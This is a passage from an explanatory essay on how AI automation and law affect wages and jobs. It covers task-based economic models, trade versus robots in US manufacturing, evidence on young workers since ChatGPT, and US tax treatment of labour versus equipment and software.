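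In one economic model, tasks are ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines can do harder tasks as computing improves. Wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. Automation lowers pay by crowding people into fewer remaining tasks. Investment in machines raises pay because production requires both the automated tasks and the ones people still do. If a factory can make ten times as many parts but still needs people to assemble them, it will pay assemblers a great deal.

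People lose this advantage once machines can do more than K / (K + L) of the tasks, where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of each does the same amount of work. This threshold is one-half when capital and labour are equal, and ten-elevenths when there is ten times as much capital as labour. Above it, there are more people than the remaining human tasks need, so some of them do work that machines could also do, and they earn only what a machine would.

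Automation can make wages fall suddenly. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. Legislators who waited for wages to fall would have little time to act.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
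| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything, while growth settles at 18 percent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
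| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as investment catches up |

The 5- and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The model can't show which scenario is right. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that the results depend on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses.

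A government could also decide that people should keep some jobs that machines can do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They calculate what would happen if a government in the baseline AGI scenario restricted automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government would do nothing for the first 14 years and then hold automation back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of what it could have produced.

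In this model, wages depend partly on law even when machines can do everything. But restricting automation reduces output, and a government that could collect and share the lost output could make workers far richer than the restriction would. Limits on automation make more sense if legislators doubt that later governments would share the output.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies where an economy ends up if some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work and the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) Some work in this economy is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy and food production are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without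 more of it. Hospitality and the arts may be examples.

In this model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, and the value of a person's work depends on how much computing power it saves. Suppose the computing power needed to replace an hour of Ruth's work could otherwise produce $20 worth of goods. Her hourly wage then settles at about $20. No employer would pay more, because it could rent the computing power instead. Hiring her frees that computing power for other uses, so competing employers would bid her wage up to $20. Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people, but they earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing power, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

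Wages therefore stop growing with the economy. Suppose people's work adds 60 to output and computing adds 40, so labour's share is 60 percent. If computing grows until it adds 5,940, people still earn 60, but their share falls to 1 percent. If computing grows without limit, the share approaches zero.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages are no lower than before AGI. The proof uses a thought experiment in which a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they could produce as people did before and earn their old wages. If markets are competitive and already use everyone's labour as productively as possible, the group must be earning at least as much outside the zone. Individual workers could still earn less than before, and land or other scarce resources could weaken the result.

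This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages, but the two models differ mostly in their starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation. Wages collapse only compared with the years in between, when machines do some tasks, as they do today, and make people's work on the others more valuable. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, similarly object to Restrepo that moving from today's partial automation to full automation may not benefit workers.

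The effect on workers depends on how the transition happens as well as how it ends. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI methods, each breakthrough can eliminate a type of work at once. People whose last remaining task is automated this way take an immediate pay cut. Restrepo considers how to help workers share these risks a central policy question. A legal limit on computing power might also smooth the transition, though it would delay the gains.

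### Who owns the machines

In Restrepo's model, technology drives labour's share of income towards zero, and the rest goes to the owners of computing power. But laws on property, tax and inheritance influence who those owners are. Restrepo mentions two ways to spread this income: a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and paying everyone a share of the returns. A worker who owned enough computing power could live well even if her wage had stopped growing.

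A legislature can do this only with income it can tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, with one that pays foreign owners to use it, such as Britain. The US government can tax the wealth of American owners. Britain can't tax the wealth of owners who live abroad, so it would need to tax AI companies' British revenue or the fees that leave the country. These results come from a simulation, but the basic difference in whom each country can tax doesn't depend on its details.

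Thompson and colleagues raise a problem with leaving ownership to law. If a few shareholders of AI companies become rich enough, they may gain overwhelming political power and could use it to block redistribution. Workers might then not even be paid what their work is worth, although Restrepo's model assumes they are.

### Will people still pay for people?

Many critics of these models point to work that customers want a person to do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport. Spectators watch athletes partly because running fast is hard for people, and no amount of computing power changes that. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. Few parents, for instance, would deny a sick child a far better AI doctor because they preferred a human one.

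Both examples are convincing, because patients mainly want to get well, whereas spectators want to see a person compete. Holzer's argument that people will keep an advantage in empathy, creativity and judgement is less certain than the sport example, because it depends partly on predicting what AI won't be able to do.

The effect of this demand on labour's share of income depends on how spending changes as people get richer. If they always spent 30 percent of their income on services that only people could provide, labour would receive about 30 percent of income however productive machines became. If they spent a fixed sum, labour's share would still approach zero as incomes grew. Restrepo's model rules out the first case by assuming that a finite amount of computing power can provide any service. Thompson and colleagues note that richer consumers spend a larger share of their income on health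 care, education and entertainment. But much of that spending could go to machines, so this evidence only partly supports the objection.

### Costs and physical bottlenecks

Another objection is that full automation may take a very long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people to do these tasks would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues also expect chip progress to slow as components approach the size of atoms.

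Other evidence, however, suggests that AI costs are falling quickly. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models between 2014 and 2023, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware, so slower progress in chips may matter less than it seems. Wossnig cites an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of taxes on AI usage, that the price of a unit of AI text has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, the price would fall a thousandfold in about 16 months, compared with ten years if it halved annually. The rate may not last, and it applies to text, not to the cameras and robots that a firm has to install. The objection is so much stronger for warehouses and building sites than for offices like Ruth's.

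If physical work takes longer to automate than office work, people who do it could gain for a time. Cheaper design and planning would make more building projects worthwhile, which would raise demand for builders. But former office workers would compete for the jobs they could learn. Holzer describes this happening after 1980, when factory and clerical workers displaced by computers moved into other occupations and drove down pay there.

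Physical bottlenecks help workers only when labour is what is scarce. A shortage of electricians raises electricians' pay, but a shortage of copper raises mine owners' income. Korinek and Suh tested this by adding a resource in fixed supply, with a weight of one-tenth in production, to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages, which had kept rising in the original scenario, now peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years they were no higher than the returns from the machines that could replace workers.

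## Telling the effects of technology from the effects of policy

Technology and law can both change the demand for workers, but it is hard to tell which did so in a particular country and decade because they usually change at the same time. Suppose Ruth's insurer had halved its claims department in 2023. It had just bought the program, but the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates, and a new tax rule had made software development more expensive. Payroll records would show that the clerks had gone, but not why. Managers might not give the real reason, because investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it is losing customers.

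Economists try to estimate what would have happened without a change by finding a comparison group that the change did not affect. If employment falls 12 percent in industries that install robots and 4 percent in similar industries that don't, they attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to robots. This works only if nothing else reduced employment more in the first group. The difference is also only a relative loss, and it would overstate national job losses if some of the workers moved to the industries without robots.

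### Factory jobs after 2000

US factories employed about 17 million people in 2000 and fewer than 12 million in early 2010. The number had been fairly stable from the late 1960s to 2000, although manufacturing's share of all jobs had fallen for decades.

Many commentators blamed robots for the job losses, often citing a calculation by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University. In *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), Hicks and Devaraj estimated that at 2000 levels of productivity, factories would have needed 20.9 million workers to produce what 12.1 million produced in 2010. They attributed almost 88 percent of the job losses to productivity growth.

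The Ball State method treats output as if trade had no effect on it. Suppose 100 workers at a factory make 100 chairs a day, and ten years later each worker can make 1.25 chairs a day. Without imports, sales would have grown to 125 chairs a day, and the factory would have kept all 100 workers. Because imports held sales at 100, it needs only 80. The Ball State method attributes all 20 lost jobs to productivity and none to imports.

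The productivity figures are also misleading. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), Susan Houseman traced most of the growth in manufacturing output and productivity to one fairly small industry, computers and electronics. Government statisticians adjust output for quality, so if a company sells the same number of computers at the same price, but each is twice as powerful, they record a large rise in output. Output per worker then rises even though no machine has replaced anyone. Without the computer industry, manufacturing output grew very little after 2000, and Houseman found no evidence in these figures that automation had caused the job losses.

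The main rival explanation starts with Congress's decision in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations, which passed the House 237 to 197 and the Senate 83 to 15. The United States already charged low tariffs on Chinese goods, but only under a waiver that came up for renewal every year. If the waiver had lapsed, the average tariff would have jumped from about 4 percent to about 37 percent. The vote removed this threat without cutting tariffs. An American company could now close a plant and buy from China without worrying that a tariff increase would ruin the plan a year later.

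Justin Pierce and Peter Schott used this threat to measure the effect of the law in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016). The possible tariff increase varied by product, so they compared industries that had faced a large increase with those that had faced a small one, before and after the vote. An industry at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 8 percent more employment than one at the 25th. They also looked at the European Union, where Chinese exporters had never faced such a threat, and found no similar pattern. European factories were installing robots too, so if robots had caused the American losses, the same industries should have shrunk in Europe.

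In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places instead of industries. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how much each one's industries competed with Chinese imports. Imports might also rise because American factories were already failing, so they isolated the part of the increase that matched China's exports to eight other rich countries. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. They estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In 2016, the three worked with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price to include losses at suppliers and local businesses, and estimated that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost in total between 1999 and 2011. Acemoglu and Restrepo's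 best-known estimate of jobs lost to industrial robots is about 400,000 by 2007.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the effects of Chinese imports and computers on employment in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). The places most exposed to the imports were mostly different from those with the most routine work for computers to take over. Employment fell in the places exposed to imports, while in places where computers took over routine work, the mix of jobs changed but total employment hardly did.

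I think trade mattered more than robots in that decade. But imports explain only part of the decline, and manufacturing's share of employment also fell in Germany and Japan, which had large trade surpluses. The two causes also overlap. Pierce and Schott found that plants exposed to the change in law moved towards methods that used less labour. If a factory bought robots to survive Chinese competition, researchers would attribute the lost jobs to automation or trade depending on which they were studying.

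The vote could have gone the other way, since the bill would have failed if 20 House members had switched sides. It is less clear what its failure would have changed, because China's own reforms were already raising its exports and Congress had let the low tariffs continue every year since 1980.

### Wage inequality since 1980

The dispute over wages is harder to settle, because union decline, lower minimum wages and computers affected much of the country over the same forty years.

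In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines took over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate was high for groups that did a lot of routine work in industries that automated quickly. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth, and these task losses accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in wages between groups. Adding measures of import competition, union decline and firms' market power changed the result little.

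Between 1979 and 2017, the pay of the median (middle-earning) worker grew much more slowly than productivity. In *Identifying the Policy Levers Generating Wage Suppression and Wage Inequality* (2021), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with some union funding, attributed about three-quarters of this gap to policy and to employers' growing power over workers. High unemployment, weaker unions and globalization together accounted for 55 percent of the gap. They estimated that union decline had lowered the median wage by 7.9 percent and that unnecessarily high unemployment had lowered it by about 10 percent. The falling real value of the minimum wage mattered most for low-paid workers, especially women.

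Mishel and Bivens mostly took the effect of each policy from earlier research and multiplied it by how much the policy had changed. Their total therefore depends on the quality of those earlier studies, and some of the effects may overlap. Acemoglu and Restrepo actually compare groups, but if employers took advantage of weak unions to automate, they count the result as an effect of automation.

The two sets of estimates add up to about 135 percent of the rise in inequality. Adding them makes no sense, partly because they measure different things. If every worker's pay fell by a tenth while productivity stayed the same, Mishel and Bivens would find a wider gap between pay and productivity, but Acemoglu and Restrepo would find no change in inequality, because pay would fall by the same proportion in every group.

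The other reason, which would remain even if both studies measured the same thing, is that technology and policy can cause a loss jointly. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour, and her pay falls to $24 only if her employer has a program that can do her work and she has no union contract. She would still earn $30 if her employer didn't have the program or if she had a contract. The program and the missing contract each explain the whole $6 loss, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

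Such estimates don't set a limit on what legislators can do. If technology explains 60 percent of a change, laws might still have prevented more than the other 40 percent. In the clerk's case, a contract would have prevented the entire change even though technology explains all of it.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most closely watched evidence on how today's AI affects jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then divided them into fifths.

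Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it rose about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed group ended with about 89 and the other with about 110, which gives the reported gap of 19 percent. Slightly more than half of that gap comes from the fall in exposed jobs, and the rest from growth in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

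The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Fewer workers left or lost their jobs than before, in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work.

These patterns fit what one would expect from AI, but several other things changed in 2022. The Fed started raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT. The graduates then entering the labour market had spent part of their education in the pandemic. Many offices had gone remote, which makes it harder to train a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with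 data back to 2018:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap between the groups exposed and unexposed to AI. Construction is among the work that higher rates hurt most, and AI can do little of it, so if anything higher rates should have hurt the unexposed group more. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the test may miss the effect on software companies that depended on cheap capital, because its measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

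Education is a much bigger problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. We can't tell from the data which figure is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. The smaller one is better if something else hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic.

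Some of the decline also started before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022. The other 17 came later, so the end of the boom doesn't explain them.

The gap may also be smaller nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar figures, 21.3 and 23.1 points. The difference between the sources comes mostly from education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the Bureau weights its survey may explain part of it. ADP's clients also tend to be large, so some young people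 may have found jobs at small firms that its sample leaves out.

### The tax rule for software developers

The rival explanation that involves Congress most directly is section 174 of the tax code, which covers research costs, including developers' salaries. Until the end of 2021, companies could deduct these costs in the year they paid them. The 2017 tax act made them spread domestic costs over five years and foreign costs over fifteen, starting in 2022. The change was expected to raise about $120 billion over ten years to help pay for the act's tax cuts. Many companies assumed Congress would cancel it before it took effect.

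The effect on a new company could be severe. A startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no profit. But the rule allowed only half a year's deduction in the first year, or a tenth of the total, so the startup could deduct $100,000 and was taxed on the other $900,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it owed $189,000 that it didn't have. Deductions in later years would make up for most of this if the company survived that long.

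In January 2024 the House voted 357 to 70 for a bill that would have restored the immediate deduction, but in August the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In July 2025 Congress restored the deduction for domestic research, starting with the 2025 tax year, and let smaller businesses claim refunds for the years when it was unavailable. Companies must still spread deductions for foreign research over fifteen years.

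Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss section 174 only in a footnote, and they test its effect indirectly. If the rule had caused the gap, the gap should shrink when they exclude the employers and workers the rule affected most. The gap hardly changed when they excluded computer occupations, and was only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms. The rule also gave companies only one reason to keep experienced developers while hiring fewer young ones, which is that not hiring someone is easier than dismissing them.

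The gap kept growing after Congress restored the deduction, from 15 percent in data up to July 2025, the month it acted, to 19 percent by June 2026. This also suggests that the tax rule was not the main cause, since one would otherwise expect the gap to stop growing or to narrow. But a year may be too short to rebuild teams, and companies that had moved research abroad or found other ways to save money might not reverse course. The restored deduction also complicates the comparison by making it cheaper to develop programs that replace clerks. So section 174 may well have led to some young developers losing their jobs, but it is a poor explanation for what happened to receptionists and bookkeepers.

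### The same tools in other countries

Other countries provide a better test of section 174's effect, because most of their companies don't pay US tax. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations in France too. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap was smaller among older workers. As in the United States, fewer people left their jobs, and firms that reported using AI intensively employed about as many people overall as other firms.

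The French results make it unlikely that an American tax rule caused the whole pattern. They are weaker evidence against interest rates as a cause, because the European Central Bank also raised rates in 2022. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still describes the net effect of AI on total employment as uncertain.

The Danish evidence is more reassuring, though older. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.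 But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots saved users only about 3 percent of their time, and AI programs can now do far longer tasks by themselves. The main estimates are also based on people who already had jobs, so they could miss effects on graduates whom nobody hired.

Canada's results are mixed. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49 (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada, however, has found that unemployed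 people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

In Sweden, a weaker economy and AI both seem to have affected employment. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that the overall fall in job advertisements was mainly due to the weaker economy, but young people were losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rose.

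In the United States, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase that summer.

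This is consistent with the ADP figures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café has a job, so she adds to the gap between occupations without adding to unemployment. Her problem is lower pay and a slower start to her career. The gap is therefore poor evidence of technological unemployment, at least so far.

I think AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs. It is hard to explain otherwise why several countries show similar age patterns, and why the gap kept growing after the US tax rule ended and interest rates peaked. I would not estimate the size of the effect, because half of the American gap disappears with one reasonable adjustment, and the newer Canadian study found little sign that AI had reduced youth hiring there.

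### Evidence that could separate the causes

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be more informative than comparing occupations. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use the records of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised jobs for people to integrate AI into the business, and they find that fewer people entered junior jobs at these firms. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) study adoption in 41 countries and try to separate the productivity effect, which is shared across a firm, from changes in the tasks of each type of worker.

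Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which makes its effect on jobs hard to isolate. A company that is already cutting costs may buy AI and stop hiring for the same reason. Other firms may stop hiring before they adopt anything, because they expect AI to do the work soon. The effect would be easier to measure if something unrelated to a firm's prospects determined when it got the technology, for example if a company introduced an AI tool to its offices in random order. Even then, customers might move to the offices with AI, and jobs would disappear in the offices without it.

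Each rival explanation also makes predictions that researchers could check:

- If section 174 was to blame, hiring should recover most at companies with large domestic research budgets, and least at companies that do their research abroad. Small businesses just below the limit for refunds should recover faster than those just above it.
- If interest rates were to blame, the gap should narrow after rates fall, and it should have been widest at companies that depended on new borrowing or investment.
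- If pandemic schooling was to blame, the same cohort should keep struggling as it gets older, while students who were in primary school in 2020 should do better when they start work. If AI is to blame, each new cohort should have the same trouble or worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would most like monthly records of every worker in the country, including their age and occupation. Those records could show whether the young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients found similar work at smaller firms, took worse jobs or stopped looking.

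Even with perfect records, researchers would be measuring what AI does under the laws in force at the time. To learn how much legislators could change the result, researchers would have to compare places that use the same tools under different laws. France and the United States are a promising pair, because French employers face much stricter rules on dismissal. The existing figures can't be compared directly, since the French ones count new permanent contracts and the American ones count everyone in a job. A 20% fall in one year's hiring reduces total employment by much less than 20%. If researchers counted the same thing in the same occupations in both countries, they could see whether dismissal rules protect young workers or make employers more reluctant to hire them.

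## How the tax code treats workers and machines

The US government taxes wages more heavily than the return on equipment and software. A firm can therefore save money by automating a task even when the machine uses more resources than the worker.

Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 110. Without taxes, the firm keeps the worker. A tax of 25 percent on labour and 5 percent on the machine raises these costs to 125 and 115.5, so the firm buys the machine and saves 9.5. The country spends 10 more in resources to get the same work done, and the government collects 5.5 instead of 25.

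The difference in tax rates changes the firm's decision only if the machine costs between 100 and about 119 before tax. The firm would buy a cheaper machine under equal tax rates too, and it wouldn't buy a more expensive one even at these rates.

### The tax on one more investment

The example treats the tax on the machine like a sales tax, but most taxes on capital fall on the return it earns. Economists measure them with the marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of the return on one more investment that tax takes over the investment's life:

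marginal effective tax rate = (pre-tax return − after-tax return) / pre-tax return

The pre-tax return is the least an investment must earn to cover its taxes and still give investors the return they require. If investors require 6 percent and a machine has to earn 8 percent to provide that after tax, the effective tax rate is (8 − 6) / 8, or 25 percent.

The marginal effective tax rate on a machine depends heavily on when the firm can deduct the machine's cost from its taxable income. Suppose a company pays $100 for a machine that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. If the company deducts the $100 when the machine wears out, it pays the 21 percent corporate tax on a profit of $10, or $2.10. Its return falls from 10 percent to 7.9 percent, so the marginal effective tax rate is 21 percent.

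If the company can deduct the $100 immediately, it saves $21 in tax on its other income, so the machine costs it $79 after tax. A year later it pays 21 percent of $110 in tax and keeps $86.90. That is a 10 percent return on $79, the same as its return before tax, so the marginal effective tax rate is zero. The company still pays tax, but the government has in effect paid 21 percent of the machine's price in return for 21 percent of the proceeds.

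Borrowing can push the rate below zero. If the company borrows the $79 at 10 percent, it can also deduct the interest, so it breaks even on a machine that earns only 7.9 percent. If the lender pays no tax on the interest, the rate is (7.9 − 10) / 7.9, or about −27 percent. A negative rate is a subsidy because the company can profitably buy a machine that would lose money if there were no taxes.

### Estimating the bias towards machines

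Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, measured US taxes on labour and on equipment and software, and used the task model to estimate how these taxes affect jobs. They put the tax on labour at 25.5 percent of what an employer pays, mainly from the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10 percent. Including the public benefits that people lose when they find work raises it to 33.5 percent. The tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax act. Faster deductions explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

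Acemoglu and colleagues then calculated which taxes would raise the same revenue with the least harm. The usual rule is to set lower taxes on things that people would supply much less of if they were taxed. In their estimates, a 1 percent increase in the share of income that people keep after tax raises the supply of labour by 0.7 percent and the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. These figures alone would justify fairly similar tax rates. But workers who lose their jobs typically suffer a lasting pay cut of about 15 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that the market provides too few good jobs even without taxes. They therefore calculate that the best tax rates are 18.22 percent on labour and 26.65 percent on capital.

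Moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. With today's workforce, the employment gain would be roughly 6.5 million jobs if it came entirely from hiring rather than longer hours. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of a 0.38 percent increase in consumption.

The economists who discussed the paper at its presentation mostly questioned its estimate of how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes. Robert Hall thought the response is far stronger, because wealthy people provide most of the capital. He suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, the actual rate in the 2010s. Lawrence Katz pointed out that investors can also move their money abroad. Acemoglu replied that the best studies find a response of around 0.7, but admitted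 that the estimates vary a lot. Eric Zwick objected that the model includes imperfections in the labour market but none in the capital market. When Acemoglu and colleagues added equally large imperfections to the capital market, the gains fell by about half. The conclusion that the United States taxes labour too heavily relative to capital holds under most of these changes, but the 4 percent figure is only a rough guide.

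### What Congress changed in 2025

Since 2002, Congress has mostly lowered the tax on equipment through bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct much or all of an asset's cost in the year they start using it. The deductible share started at 30 percent and reached 100 percent under the 2017 act. It had fallen to 40 percent by 2025 and would have reached zero in 2027. The 2025 reconciliation act, P.L. 119-21, permanently restored the full deduction for equipment and software, and extended it to factory buildings.

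The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares the rates before and after the act. In the table, the rates before the act and now are for corporations that borrow about a third of the asset's cost, which is typical. The last column shows the change in a corporation's yearly cost of using the asset, including its loss of value.

| Corporate investment | Tax rate before the act | Tax rate now | Tax rate now if the firm borrows the full cost | Change in yearly cost of use |
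| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −21.2% | −2.5% |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −23.3% | −1.7% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | −23.3% | −1.7% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −146.4% | −2.5% |
| Training specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% | −23.3% | 0.0% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% | −23.3% | −15.5% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 2.8% | −0.1% |

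The tax rate on off-the-shelf software fell by 18 percentage points, but the cost of using it fell by less than 2 percent. Software loses value so quickly that a dollar's worth has to earn about 78 cents a year, and about 71 cents of that makes up for the lost value. The tax applies to the small return that remains. Factory buildings last for decades, so the return makes up much more of the cost of using them, and the tax has a larger effect on that cost.

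For Ruth's insurer, the act therefore matters less than the tax rates suggest. If the program cost $4 a form under the old rules, the act would save the insurer at most 7 cents a form. The employer's half of the payroll tax makes up about 36 cents of the $5 it costs to have Ruth check a form. Removing that tax would do more to protect her job than reversing the act, though neither would make her cheaper than the program.

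The Congressional Research Service also expects only a small effect on investment. It estimates that the 2.2 percent fall in the average yearly cost of using business assets will raise investment by about 1.3 percent.

### Servers, software and subscriptions

The effect of bonus depreciation on AI depends on who owns the equipment. Computers are five-year property under the tax code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025), so bonus depreciation lets the owner of a data centre deduct the full cost of its servers immediately. On $1 million of servers, the deduction saves $210,000 in tax in the first year. Without bonus depreciation, the company would save the same amount over six tax years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, getting the money sooner is worth about $23,000, or 2.3 percent of the servers' price.

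The deduction covers servers, and *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*, by the accounting firm BDO, lists cooling and electrical systems among the other parts of a data centre that can qualify. Equipment can make up as much as 70 percent of a facility's cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*. Owners must normally deduct the cost of the building over 39 years, so they hire consultants to get as much of the project as possible classified as equipment.

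An insurer that buys a program outright can now deduct the price immediately too. If its own developers write the program, their salaries fall under section 174, and the insurer can again deduct them immediately as long as the work takes place in the United States.

Many firms rent the AI they use, paying for a subscription or by the amount of text processed. Firms could already deduct these fees as ordinary running costs in the year they paid them, so if Ruth's insurer rents its program, the 2025 act changes nothing on its own tax return. The act lowers the costs of the company that owns the servers, and the insurer benefits only if that company cuts its prices. The insurer still saves payroll tax, which it owes on Ruth's wages but not on the fees. The blog post *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition* considers this difference more important than the revenue the government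 loses.

Some Democrats want to exclude data centres from bonus depreciation. Ron Wyden's staff on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed this for new data centres in a white paper published in August. Senator Mark Warner has a similar proposal. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes on investment, estimate that Warner's proposal would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. They warn that it could drive AI investment overseas, but they expect it to reduce long-run economic growth by less than 0.05 percent. If the effect is that small, the tax break probably has little influence on how much AI companies build, and removing it would protect few jobs.

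### The argument that the code is already neutral

Tax neutrality means that taxes don't change the choices firms make. It was a common theme among the experts Leddy surveyed in August 2026 for *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. But supporters of neutrality disagree about whether bonus depreciation achieves it.

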